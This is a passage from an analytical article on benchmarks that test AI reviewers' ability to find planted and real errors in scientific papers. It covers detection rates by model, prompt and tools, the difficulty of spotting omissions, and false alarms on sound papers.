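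The model that writes the errors also affects how many are found. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, AI reviewers found on average 62% of the errors written by GPT-5 but only 43% of those written by Grok 4. In FLAWS, by contrast, GPT-5's errors were harder to find than Gemini's. DeepSeek's model found 28% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's, most likely because GPT-5 had removed many more of its own errors as too easy. Since detection rates depend on the model that wrote the errors and on the filter as well as on the reviewer, rates from different benchmarks cannot be used to rank AI reviewers.

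Nguyen and colleagues raise a related concern, that the models used to write and check the errors may share blind spots with the models being tested. If so, the benchmark will contain too many mistakes that models can detect and too few that only human experts would catch. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that their blind spots differ.

Most papers probably don't contain 15 mistakes of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues planted. So many errors might make a reviewer more suspicious, or take up comments that it would otherwise have made about the most serious one. Zubeldia and colleagues spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, so that each copy had only four, but they caution that their types of error may not match those that occur naturally.

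An AI reviewer with web access could also look up the original paper and see what had changed. Teo and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their benchmark. It also applies to SPECS, since the pipeline could search the web and the original papers were public. The significance stage was supposed to search only for related work, and there is no evidence that it compared versions, but such a test is safer with web access switched off.

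Teo and colleagues also tested the same AI reviewers on both planted and real errors. Their best system found more than 70% of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. It found 26% of the mistakes that had led authors to withdraw their papers, even when the judge accepted any similar criticism. The other systems also did worse on real errors than on planted ones. But the planted errors were in machine-learning papers, which the systems were designed for, while most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to score the reviews against. The results are therefore consistent with planted errors being easier to find, but they do not show how much easier.

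## Which errors are missed and what raises the detection rate

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve review systems on the same 357 errors, varying the model, the prompt and the tools, to find out why some AI reviewers catch more errors than others.

### The same errors for twelve systems

A language model planted errors of four types, at three levels of severity, in copies of 30 preprints, 15 from astrophysics and 15 from machine learning. The preprints date from April and July 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended, so no model could have learned the original text in training. These examples come from the astrophysics papers.

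| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited figure of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | Cited observations of gas clouds become simulations | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | 0.34 becomes 0.35, in the abstract only | −1.5 becomes −5.1, in the abstract only | 40% of models are impossible and "the remaining 75%" are possible |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | An equation gains a term with the wrong units |
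| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | An "expanding phase" becomes a "contracting phase" in one place | The abstract contradicts the body about computing costs |

The next table gives the percentage of errors that nine of the systems found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. The short prompt is the one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long prompt is the 978 lines of instructions.

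| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
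| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

The other three systems were public review programs. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41% of the astrophysics errors and did not review the machine-learning papers. Two small open models found less than 3% of the errors in either field, even though their developers had trained them specifically to review machine-learning papers.

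Citation errors were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, every system except Skepthical missed at least 73% of them. A paper that misreports another paper can still be internally consistent, so a reviewer must know the cited work or read it to catch the error.

More severe errors were usually easier to find, but general errors were an exception. In machine learning, the systems that found more than a handful of errors caught on average 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. Many of the subtle errors are typos, which models spot easily. The clear ones include methods that don't match the results and claims about evidence that isn't in the paper. For example, one altered sentence mentions a problem seen "in our preliminary checks", but the paper reports no such checks. AI reviewers can therefore catch most of a paper's typos and still miss about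 half of these more important errors.

Because there were only 15 papers per field, the totals in the table are uncertain by about five to nine percentage points in either direction. They may also be slightly too high. One of the researchers scored the reviews of one paper without seeing the AI judges' verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges had counted an error as found and the researcher had not.

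### The effect of the model and the prompt

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5's detection rate was about 49 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in astrophysics and 53 points higher in machine learning. Most of the gap came from numerical and mathematical errors. Gemini found only one of the 42 mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers.

Gemini could find many more errors with the long prompt, which raised its detection rate by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 17 and 28 points, and GPT-5.5 gained 1 and 17. A low score with the short prompt therefore partly reflects what a model includes in a referee report without being told what to check.

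The long prompt helped Claude Code even more, by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. The model, tools and access to other papers were the same with the short and long prompts. In astrophysics, Claude Code with the short prompt read the paper and replied. With the long prompt, it typically worked through nine steps, and across the whole set of papers it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts to check calculations.

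To find out which part of the long prompt mattered, the researchers wrote a 471-word version that names four things to check (citations, numbers, mathematics and consistency between sections), with a brief example of each. The shorter prompt produced 24 of the 32 points Claude Code had gained in astrophysics and 32 of the 39 in machine learning. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the model what kinds of error to look for, and a smaller part came from detailed instructions on how to look.

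The prompt may also help less with ordinary manuscripts, because it names the four types of error that the researchers planted, whereas an editor doesn't know in advance what is wrong with a paper. Telling a model to look for some errors can also make it miss others. In astrophysics, the 471-word prompt raised Gemini's detection rate for numbers and mathematics but cut its rate for general errors from 27% to 11%. Claude Code's rate for general errors fell from 44% to 33%.

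The long prompt raised GPT-5.5's detection rate by 17 points, and a longer list of criticisms doesn't explain the gain. On the unaltered machine-learning papers, the model reported 69 definite problems with the long prompt and 131 with the short one.

### Tools and the Skepthical pipeline

Tools did not help a model that had no instructions to use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, found fewer errors than that model did in a single request without tools. With the long prompt, tools raised the detection rate in astrophysics papers by 12 percentage points for errors in numbers and 16 for errors in mathematics. They made no significant difference in machine learning, probably because those papers have fewer calculations to check. The typical machine-learning paper had five displayed equations, compared with 12 in astrophysics.

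Skepthical's compulsory checks are divided among four modules, which run at the same time and use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

- General issues: Two models review the paper with a checklist, and a third merges their reports. Another model reads the paper without a checklist.
- Mathematics: One model copies out the central equations and derivations. A model from a different company checks the copies and compares standard formulas with their usual form. Algebra software then tests the equations, partly by substituting random values for the variables, and another program checks the units.
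- Numbers: Two models separately list numerical statements, such as a row of a table and its total. The program keeps the statements that both models listed, and ordinary code does the arithmetic.
- Citations: A model selects up to ten important claims that rest on other papers. The program downloads the cited papers, and another model judges whether each one supports the claim, using nothing but that paper. A second round adds up to three claims that look suspicious.

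Reading the cited papers seems to have helped catch citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which read them, found 47% of these errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code with the long prompt. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but its logs show that it never did. One planted error removed the words limiting a cited result to certain particle reactions, so that it appeared to hold for all of them. The altered sentence is plausible, and the surest way to catch the error is to open the cited paper.

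In machine learning, Skepthical's rate was only slightly higher, at 53%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 58% without opening any cited papers. Zubeldia and colleagues give two reasons why the single models did better in machine learning than in astrophysics. More of the machine-learning errors, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper, could be caught with general knowledge of the field. This was true of 14 of the 45 citation errors, compared with four of 45 in astrophysics. The models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seems to be better. The researchers calculated that the mix of errors explains about a quarter of the improvement, and they attribute the rest to the models' knowledge.

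The researchers' explanation is less certain because the two fields also differed in which model wrote the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine-learning errors, and in other benchmarks the choice of model strongly affected how many errors reviewers found. If Gemini's citation errors were simply easier to find, Skepthical should have improved too. It improved only slightly, which favors the researchers' explanation, but Skepthical can verify only the claims it selects, which may have limited its score.

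The citation module's main weakness was how it selected claims to check. Skepthical found 21 of the 45 citation errors in astrophysics. The citation module's report identified 11 of them, and the other ten appeared only elsewhere in the review. Those ten are 22% of the 45 errors, the same rate as GPT-5.5 with the short prompt, so the downloaded papers probably account for Skepthical's lead. Most of the errors the module missed were in claims it had never selected. Raising the limit above ten claims would probably catch more of them, but it would cost more.

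The mathematics module contributed less, identifying only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found in astrophysics papers. The models that read the whole paper found most of the rest.

Skepthical found about as many errors overall as one good model with a short list of things to check. It found 71% in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, not significantly more than the 69% and 76% that GPT-5.5 found with the 471-word prompt. Skepthical costs about $2.40 per paper, against roughly $0.50 for a single request to a model. It does better on some kinds of error, such as misreported citations in less familiar fields, and it raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.5 did with that prompt.

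### Pooling several reviewers

Pooling the findings of several reviewers or several runs raises the detection rate when they miss different errors. If two reviewers each find 60% of the errors, and their findings are statistically independent, together they find 84% of the errors, but only 36% are found by both. An editor who keeps every finding misses the fewest errors but has to read every false alarm. Keeping only the findings that both reviewers made reduces the false alarms but misses more errors. Skepthical's numbers module takes this second approach, checking only statements that two models both listed.

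Pooling the errors found by several AI reviewers raised the detection rate in two studies. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had several language models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the language models found 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar gain when they combined six models.

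A system that finds fewer errors on its own can still add a lot when combined with others. The commercial tool Refine.ink found 57 errors, fewer than several language models, but it found more of the errors missed by the best model than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5.

Running the same model three times, by contrast, found no additional errors. This suggests that a model mostly misses the same errors each time and that a pool needs different models. Litvak cautions that he didn't vary the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Repeated runs may also help more with other kinds of error, since GPT-5 found some of the FLAWS errors it had missed on an earlier attempt.

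In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. The 11 systems in the published results made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or about 364 per paper. The ten additional systems made more than 3,100 comments and found 22 more planted errors. Some of those comments will have identified genuine flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked how many. A smaller pool would be more efficient, because the first few systems provide most of the gain.

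Seven of the 100 errors, all of them deletions, were missed by all 11 systems. If the systems' misses had been independent and every error equally hard to find, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they should have found all 100.

### Errors of omission

The models found nearly all of the errors Litvak tried first, so he made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it. He removed a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis required, and the sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome.

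One of the seven errors that no system found concerns preregistration, the practice of publicly recording a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Litvak deleted the original paper's preregistration section and its statement that it reported all measures, experimental conditions and participant exclusions.

These statements matter because researchers can produce an impressive result by measuring many things and reporting only what worked. Suppose a study measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a treatment that does nothing. Each outcome has a 5% chance of appearing statistically significant by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the paper reports only that outcome, the treatment appears to work. Readers can rule this out if the paper truthfully states that it reports every measure. Without that statement, they cannot tell whether the outcome was the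 only one measured or the best of 20. A careful reviewer would therefore ask about unreported measures, but none of the AI systems did.

A contradiction is easier to notice than an omission because both conflicting passages are on the page. The altered psychology paper reads normally throughout. To find the problem, a reviewer has to think of the missing statement and then check that it isn't there. Every paper also leaves out many things that don't matter, so the reviewer must know which omissions are important.

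Language models have had trouble detecting omissions even when they could compare two versions of a text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were missing. The best model scored 71% on a measure that combines detection rate and precision. The researchers also tested three models on finding inserted lines, and each scored at least 86%.

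Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on relevant parts of the text as it writes. Attention matches against words that are present, and a deleted line leaves nothing to match. When the researchers put a marker wherever something was missing, scores rose by 36% on average. This fits their explanation, but a marker would make the task easier for any reader. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better at this simple comparison.

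More recent work found the same weakness in a task closer to peer review. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models check medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They gave the models pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single error, and measured how often the models gave the faulty note the lower score (50% by chance). When the error was an added or altered fact, the models did this for 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design of the check, but the rate fell to 50% to 63% when the error was a missing fact. Rewording the question and taking a vote among several answers did not solve the problem.

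The gap is even larger for smaller models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a 2026 study of how models correct answer keys, a small model caught 71% of the wrong answers that researchers had added to a key but only 10% of the correct answers they had removed. A larger version of the model narrowed the gap mainly by proposing many unsupported additions.

Fox and colleagues improved detection by replacing one open question with many specific ones. A model listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each was in the note. One version of this method detected 37% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 6% of the correct ones. Another detected 25%, with false alarms on 3%.

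An AI reviewer has no transcript of the research to compare with the paper, but it can check the paper against a list of what such a paper should contain. Asking "Does the paper state that it reports all measures and exclusions?" would probably have revealed the missing statement in the psychology paper. A checklist cannot anticipate every omission, though. If a step is necessary only because of an unusual feature of one experiment, a reviewer has to understand the experiment to notice that the step is missing.

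No human reviewers took Litvak's test, so it is less clear that they would have caught the seven deletions. People may be better than models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught missing information in medical notes about as often as other errors. A missing preregistration statement is also an ambiguous case, because many sound studies have no preregistration, and a reviewer who complained about it every time would often be raising a routine objection.

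### Faulty links between results and conclusions

Some errors can be found from the paper alone, but only by reasoning about what it says. For instance, a paper might show that two things occur together and conclude that one causes the other. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers respond to such errors, using 133 papers accepted by leading conferences on AI and language processing.

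A language model mapped how each paper's results support its conclusions and how those conclusions support its main findings. It then made 391 faulty copies by breaking one of these links in each. In some copies it presented a correlation as a cause or removed a condition from a claim. In others it weakened a result but left the conclusion unchanged, or added a conclusion that no experiment supported. One altered paper reports a 5% gain in accuracy and then claims a further gain of 7% that no experiment showed. Three researchers examined 92 of the copies and judged that about 90% of the edits made the paper less sound.

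The team also made 540 harmless copies, with changes such as British spelling or a different layout, because AI reviews vary even when nothing important in a paper changes. For the reviewers they examined, only 27% to 57% of the points matched between a review of the original paper and a review of a harmless copy.

Dycke and Gurevych compared each system's review of an altered copy of a paper with its review of the original on three measures: how many aspects of the research logic the review discussed, what share of its statements were positive, and what score it gave. They did not check whether the review mentioned the planted fault. A reviewer that noticed the faults should on average discuss the logic more, praise the paper less and lower the score. None of the 12 AI reviewers did so significantly more for the faulty copies than for the harmless ones.

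This is strong evidence that the faults had little effect on the verdicts, but weaker evidence that the reviewers never detected them. To validate their method, the researchers built an artificial reviewer that always reported the fault and lowered the paper's score, and the method easily detected these changes. But this reviewer otherwise only paraphrased one existing review, so its reviews varied much less than real ones. If a real AI reviewer added one correct comment to one review in five, ordinary variation between reviews could hide the effect on the averages.

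The models are also old. The journal version of the study came out in 2026, but the researchers ran the reviewers between May and July 2025. The newest model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Others included GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 and Microsoft's small Phi-4. One specialized reviewer used Llama 2, from 2023. The researchers did not test OpenAI's strongest reasoning models of the time. They also removed the papers' appendices and cut off the ends of papers that were too long for a model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey from September 2026, cites the study when it cautions that a model can write strong criticism without being sensitive to whether a paper is sound. That is a fair description of the models tested in 2025, but it may not apply to later ones.

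Newer models find many conceptual errors. For *SciReview*, a benchmark presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, experts wrote research texts and planted errors that seem plausible in context but have serious consequences. They left out mistakes that a reader could catch by looking up a fact. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the planted errors on average, even though the researchers had used several leading models to select difficult errors. However, no model found every error in more than one text.

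GPT-5.4's score fell to 10% under a strict rule that gave no credit for any attempt containing a false alarm, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. *SciReview* interprets the change in ranking as a sign that a high detection rate can come from matching surface patterns instead of working through the argument. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.4 reports more possible problems. A reviewer that correctly explains five errors but adds one false alarm gets no credit under the strict rule.

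The results of Zubeldia and colleagues also suggest progress. In their study, the stronger systems found on average 69% of the blatant general errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. These errors include claims that go far beyond a paper's evidence, much like some of the faults that Dycke and Gurevych planted.

Newer models are therefore probably better at noticing faulty reasoning, but how much better is unknown. *SciReview* and Zubeldia and colleagues counted the errors that reviewers identified, while Dycke and Gurevych measured whether the reviews became more critical. A model could mention an unsupported conclusion and still recommend accepting the paper. Dycke and Gurevych have released their altered papers, so researchers could run current models on them and use both measures.

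## False alarms on sound papers

The same detection rate can come with few false alarms or many. In Litvak's test on ten psychology papers, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning made about 440 comments besides those that identified the 71 planted errors. Each paper would have about two false alarms if 5% of those 440 comments were wrong, and 22 if half were.

### How often a flagged paper really has an error

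Suppose an AI reviewer screens 1,000 submissions for fatal errors, meaning errors that invalidate the main result. It flags 80% of the papers that have one and 10% of the papers that don't. The table compares the results when 10% of the submissions have a fatal error and when 2% do.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a fatal error | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 16 |
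| Sound papers | 900 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged papers | 170 | 114 |
| Share of flagged papers with a fatal error | 47% | 14% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in both columns, but at the lower base rate six out of seven flagged papers are sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relation:

odds of an error after a flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ share of sound papers flagged)

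Here the ratio in brackets is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. With a base rate of 10%, a flag raises the odds that a paper is flawed from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. With a base rate of 2%, it raises them from 1:49 to 8:49, or 14%. If a reviewer flags sound and flawed papers equally often, the ratio is 1 and a flag carries no information, however high the detection rate.

When errors are rare, raising the detection rate does little to make flags more reliable. If the reviewer caught every fatal error but still flagged 10% of sound papers, 53% of its flags would be correct at the higher base rate and 17% at the lower one. If it still caught only 80% of fatal errors but flagged just 1% of sound papers, the figures would be 90% and 62%.

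An AI reviewer whose flags are mostly wrong can still save work if experts check each flagged paper. At the 2% base rate, they would read 114 papers and find 16 of the 20 fatal errors, or about seven papers per error. Without the AI reviewer, they would read about 50 papers per error. But an editor who rejected every flagged paper without checking would reject 98 sound papers along with the 16 flawed ones.

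Base rates also differ between kinds of error. Nearly every manuscript has a typo or an unclear sentence, so complaints about these are often right. Fatal errors are much less common, so an AI reviewer whose minor comments are mostly right can still be wrong in most of its claims that a paper's main result fails.

### The cost of checking repeated runs

In the example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of including the paper's critical error. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds the error is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 65% for ten runs.

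| Runs | Problems to check | Chance that the critical error is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 41% |
| 10 | 100 | 65% |
| 20 | 200 | 88% |
| 30 | 300 | 96% |

Each block of ten runs requires 100 checks, but the second block adds only 23 percentage points and the third only 8. If each check took five minutes, 100 of them would take more than eight hours.

Jayaram and colleagues note that repeated runs also lower precision, because each run can add new false alarms while finding the same critical error again. A single run that lists ten candidates has a 10% chance of including the critical error, which averages one critical error per 100 candidates. Thirty runs list 300 candidates and have a 96% chance of including it, or about one per 310. Some of the other candidates may be real but less serious problems, so these figures understate the list's value to an author who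 wants to fix everything.

An editor has to check even more candidates per error found when most papers have no critical error. If an editor ran the model ten times on each of 100 papers, ten of which had a critical error, the editor would have 10,000 candidates to check and could expect to find six or seven of the errors, or one for about every 1,500 checks.

Keeping only the problems that at least two runs report would shorten the list, but the chance that at least two of ten independent runs report the critical error is only 26%. This kind of voting works well for errors that a model usually notices, but it discards most of the errors that a model finds only occasionally, which repeated runs are supposed to catch.

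Real runs of one model are not independent, and Litvak's repeated runs found no additional errors, so ten runs will probably give less than the example's 65% chance of success. The false alarms may repeat too, in which case removing duplicates would leave far fewer than 100 candidates.

At a journal, much of the burden of false alarms can fall on authors, who often have to answer every comment. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, describes an AI-generated list of more than 30 points about a single paper.

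### False alarms on unaltered preprints

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave each system the 30 original preprints, without planted errors, and measured what share of its flags were false. In astrophysics, this share was below 9% for every system except the two small open models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the other nine systems and 12% to 23% for the remaining three, the single models with the long prompt. For Skepthical, 2.8% of 106 flags were false in astrophysics and 4.0% of 99 were false in machine learning.

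To decide which flags were false, the researchers first had GPT-4.1 pick out the definite problems each review raised. It left out tentative comments and matters of interpretation, so these rates don't cover everything an author would have to read. How each flag was then checked depended on its type.

- Citations: Two models from different companies read the cited paper and judged the flag, with a third model to break ties.
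- Numbers: A model turned the flag into a specific calculation, a second call to the model confirmed that the numbers appeared in the paper, and Python code did the arithmetic.
- Mathematics: Skepthical's own mathematics module tested the claim.
- General issues: Three models from different companies read the full paper and voted.

Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the leading systems, the checks found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematics flags accounted for half of all false alarms in both fields.

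Part of this gap may come from base rates. Most equations in a preprint are probably right, but almost every preprint has some inconsistency or unclear passage, so a model is more likely to be wrong when it flags an equation than when it flags one of these other problems. Models also make mistakes when following an argument. Jayaram and colleagues list false claims that a proof is wrong among the most common problems in their trials. They say they fixed two other common problems, outdated knowledge and misread PDF files, with better search and file processing, but were still working on this one. A web search can show that a cited theorem doesn't exist, but it usually can't show whether a step in a new proof is valid.

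The 67% may be too high or too low, because it depends on Skepthical's mathematics module. If the module misread an equation, it could reject a valid objection or confirm a mistaken one. Skepthical's own low rate is also less convincing, because a misreading that led the module to flag a correct equation during the review could lead it to confirm the flag afterward.

The 3% for general issues has a different weakness because the judges were language models, which may find a complaint reasonable for the same reasons that another model made it. Their votes agreed only moderately, and the researchers did not compare the verdicts with a person's. People checked the flags in *To Err Is Human* and found about 17% to be false, although that study used a different checker and different papers. Ratings by scientists who know the field, such as those Kim and colleagues collected, are better evidence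 of whether criticisms are correct.

### How the prompt changes the false-alarm rate

The next table gives the percentage of flags that were false in astrophysics and in machine learning with the one-sentence prompt, the 471-word checklist and the long prompt.

| System | Short prompt | 471-word prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.9 | 19.3 / 10.9 | 5.2 / 11.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7 / 9.2 | 17.1 / 21.4 | 3.4 / 13.0 |
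| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0 / 3.5 | 27.3 / 21.4 | 5.6 / 22.7 |
| Claude Code | 7.4 / 7.4 | 16.7 / 12.0 | 3.5 / 6.8 |

In astrophysics, the 471-word prompt greatly increased the share of false flags for every system, mostly because of extra mathematics flags. For Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the detection rate from 37% to 53% but also raised the share of false flags from 1% to 19%. With the long prompt, the model's detection rate was still 53%, but only 5% of its flags were false. The extra instructions therefore removed most of the additional false alarms, a benefit that the detection rate alone would not show.

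A plausible explanation is that telling a model to check mathematics encourages it to report doubtful equations, while telling it how to check them leads it to report fewer. But the long prompt did not have this advantage for single models reviewing machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 had fewer false flags with the long prompt than with the 471-word one, while the other two models had slightly more.

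The false-alarm rate can also rise when the number of false alarms falls. On the machine-learning preprints, GPT-5.5 raised 12 false alarms among 131 flags (9%) with the short prompt and nine among 69 (13%) with the long prompt. The long prompt roughly halved the number of general criticisms, which are rarely wrong, so it removed many correct flags. Authors would still have had fewer false alarms to deal with. Conversely, a developer could lower a reviewer's false-alarm rate by having it add safe, minor comments to every review.

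### Why unaltered papers are not necessarily sound

Nobody had established that the unaltered preprints were sound, and Skepthical's results suggest that they were not. Only about three of its 106 flags in astrophysics were false, so the rest, about seven per paper, were genuine problems or ambiguous. Many of the problems may have been minor, because a flag could count as genuine without affecting the paper's conclusions.

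Skepthical's 2.8% is a share of flags, so an editor cannot substitute it for the 10% of sound papers flagged in the example with 1,000 submissions. With an average of seven flags per paper, Skepthical probably flagged most of the papers.

The number of false alarms per paper is more useful here because it doesn't depend on how many correct flags a reviewer also raises. Skepthical raised about three false alarms in 15 astrophysics papers and four in 15 machine-learning papers, or roughly one for every four or five papers. GPT-5.5 with the short prompt raised 12 in 15 machine-learning papers, or four for every five. If false alarms are spread randomly across papers, about 20% of papers would get at least one from Skepthical and 55% from GPT-5.5. These estimates are rough because they rest on few false alarms and on the verdicts of AI judges. They also count false alarms of every severity, and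 a mistaken complaint about a rounded number does much less damage than a mistaken claim that the main theorem is false.

### Reviews of articles from leading journals

Another approach is to use papers that have already passed demanding reviews. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) collected 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals in general science, the life sciences and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Two proprietary language models and two open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, each wrote a peer-review report on every article.

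Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun concludes that the models have low specificity, a term from medical testing that here means the share of sound papers a reviewer lets through.

This conclusion assumes that the published articles were sound. Passing human review is limited evidence of that, although Hamroun describes such journals as the closest thing to a gold standard in the current system. In the *BMJ* experiment, reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in each paper. Review at leading journals is more demanding than a check by a single reviewer, but some of the 200 articles probably still contain errors that their reviewers missed.

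The conclusion also treats a harsh recommendation as a false alarm, but a reviewer can request revision without claiming that something is wrong. The reviewer may want another experiment, a clearer account of the methods or a more cautious conclusion, and these requests may be reasonable even though the journal published the paper without them. A reviewer may also recommend rejection because a result seems unimportant. Counting false alarms would require checking the individual criticisms behind the 605 recommendations.

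Human reviewers at leading journals often ask for major revisions too, at least in the first round. The models read articles already revised to meet the journals' requirements, so one would expect fewer such requests than in a first round, though it isn't clear how many fewer. Having human reviewers read the same articles as new submissions, without knowing they had been published, would show whether 75.6% is unusually harsh.

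The disagreement among the models is stronger evidence of a problem, because it doesn't depend on the articles being sound. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 35 of the 200 articles (17.5%), and another did so for all 200. The other two models gave 370 of the 605 harsh reviews, an average of 92.5% each. For 165 articles, the most lenient model and the harshest one gave opposite verdicts, so an author's chance of a favorable recommendation depended mainly on which model the journal used.

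The verdicts of the model that flagged every published article are useless for sorting papers. It could not have flagged flawed papers more often than sound ones, so its recommendation cannot raise the odds that a paper has an error. Its written criticisms may still be valuable, but an editor would have to read them to find out.

Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each article. The models found between 34 and 121 of the 200 flaws (17.0% to 60.5%). The evidence for low sensitivity (a low detection rate) is better than the evidence for low specificity because the planted flaws provide a known answer. The rates are well below those in Rust's study of clinical trials, where the weakest model found 53%. Rust's papers all shared the same 14 types of error, which are easier to catch with one standard list than flaws fitted to many different fields.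 The two studies also used different sets of models, so the type of flaw may explain only part of the gap.

The two results show that a harsh reviewer is not always thorough. Three of the four models gave harsh reviews to nearly every article, yet even the best of the four missed about 40% of the planted flaws.

A better measure of specificity would compare a model's verdicts on the published articles with its verdicts on the altered copies. If a model recommended major revision for 90% of the published articles and 92% of the altered copies, its verdict would be almost useless for detecting the planted flaws. If the figures were 20% and 80%, a harsh verdict would be four times as likely for an altered copy. Any flaws already in a published article are also in its altered copy, so they could not explain the difference.

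## Papers with real errors, known and unknown

The flaws that Hamroun planted were known in advance but artificial. To test AI reviewers on real mistakes, researchers collect papers whose authors have admitted an error. They can also run an AI reviewer on papers with no known errors and check what it flags, which sometimes reveals unreported mistakes.

### Errors behind corrections and retractions

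Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built SPOT, an early benchmark of admitted errors. They drew on a collection of 14,000 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, the main preprint website for mathematics, physics and computer science, along with the authors' reasons. They also used PubPeer, a website where readers discuss faults in published papers. A language model selected comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper and discarded those that a reader could confirm only with other papers, data or code. The researchers then kept only papers from 2024 onward, which the tested models were less likely to have seen in training, and accepted an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it.

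The remaining 83 papers contained 91 errors. Authors had issued corrections for 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32. The errors included 37 wrong equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 mismatches between the text, tables and figures. The other nine concerned statistics, materials and experimental setups.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its flags matched one of them. In four attempts, it found 62.6% of the wrong equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, found 44.4% of the duplicated images but less than 5% of the wrong equations and proofs.

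The 6.1% probably makes o3 look worse than it was, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match a listed error as false. To justify this, they had experts check the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on two withdrawn papers. The experts found only one unlisted error, a surface area in square centimeters that should have been in square meters, but two papers are a small sample. Zhang and Abernethy ran the same version of o3 on 245 withdrawn papers and had two AI judges decide whether each flag was valid. On average, both judges accepted 29.5% of the flags on a paper, nearly five times the figure from SPOT. The papers were different and AI judges make mistakes, but the scoring rule probably explains much of the gap.

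Many of o3's flags were still wrong, and the experts' notes show how a model can make mistakes. One paper recommended an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 moles per liter in the final mixture, while its recipes gave the concentration of the acid before the chemists added it, which was 0.2 moles per liter. The model mistook this difference for a contradiction. The other paper, in mathematics, had a gap in the proofs of two main theorems. Both models criticized only Section 3, the one part of the paper that the gap did not affect.

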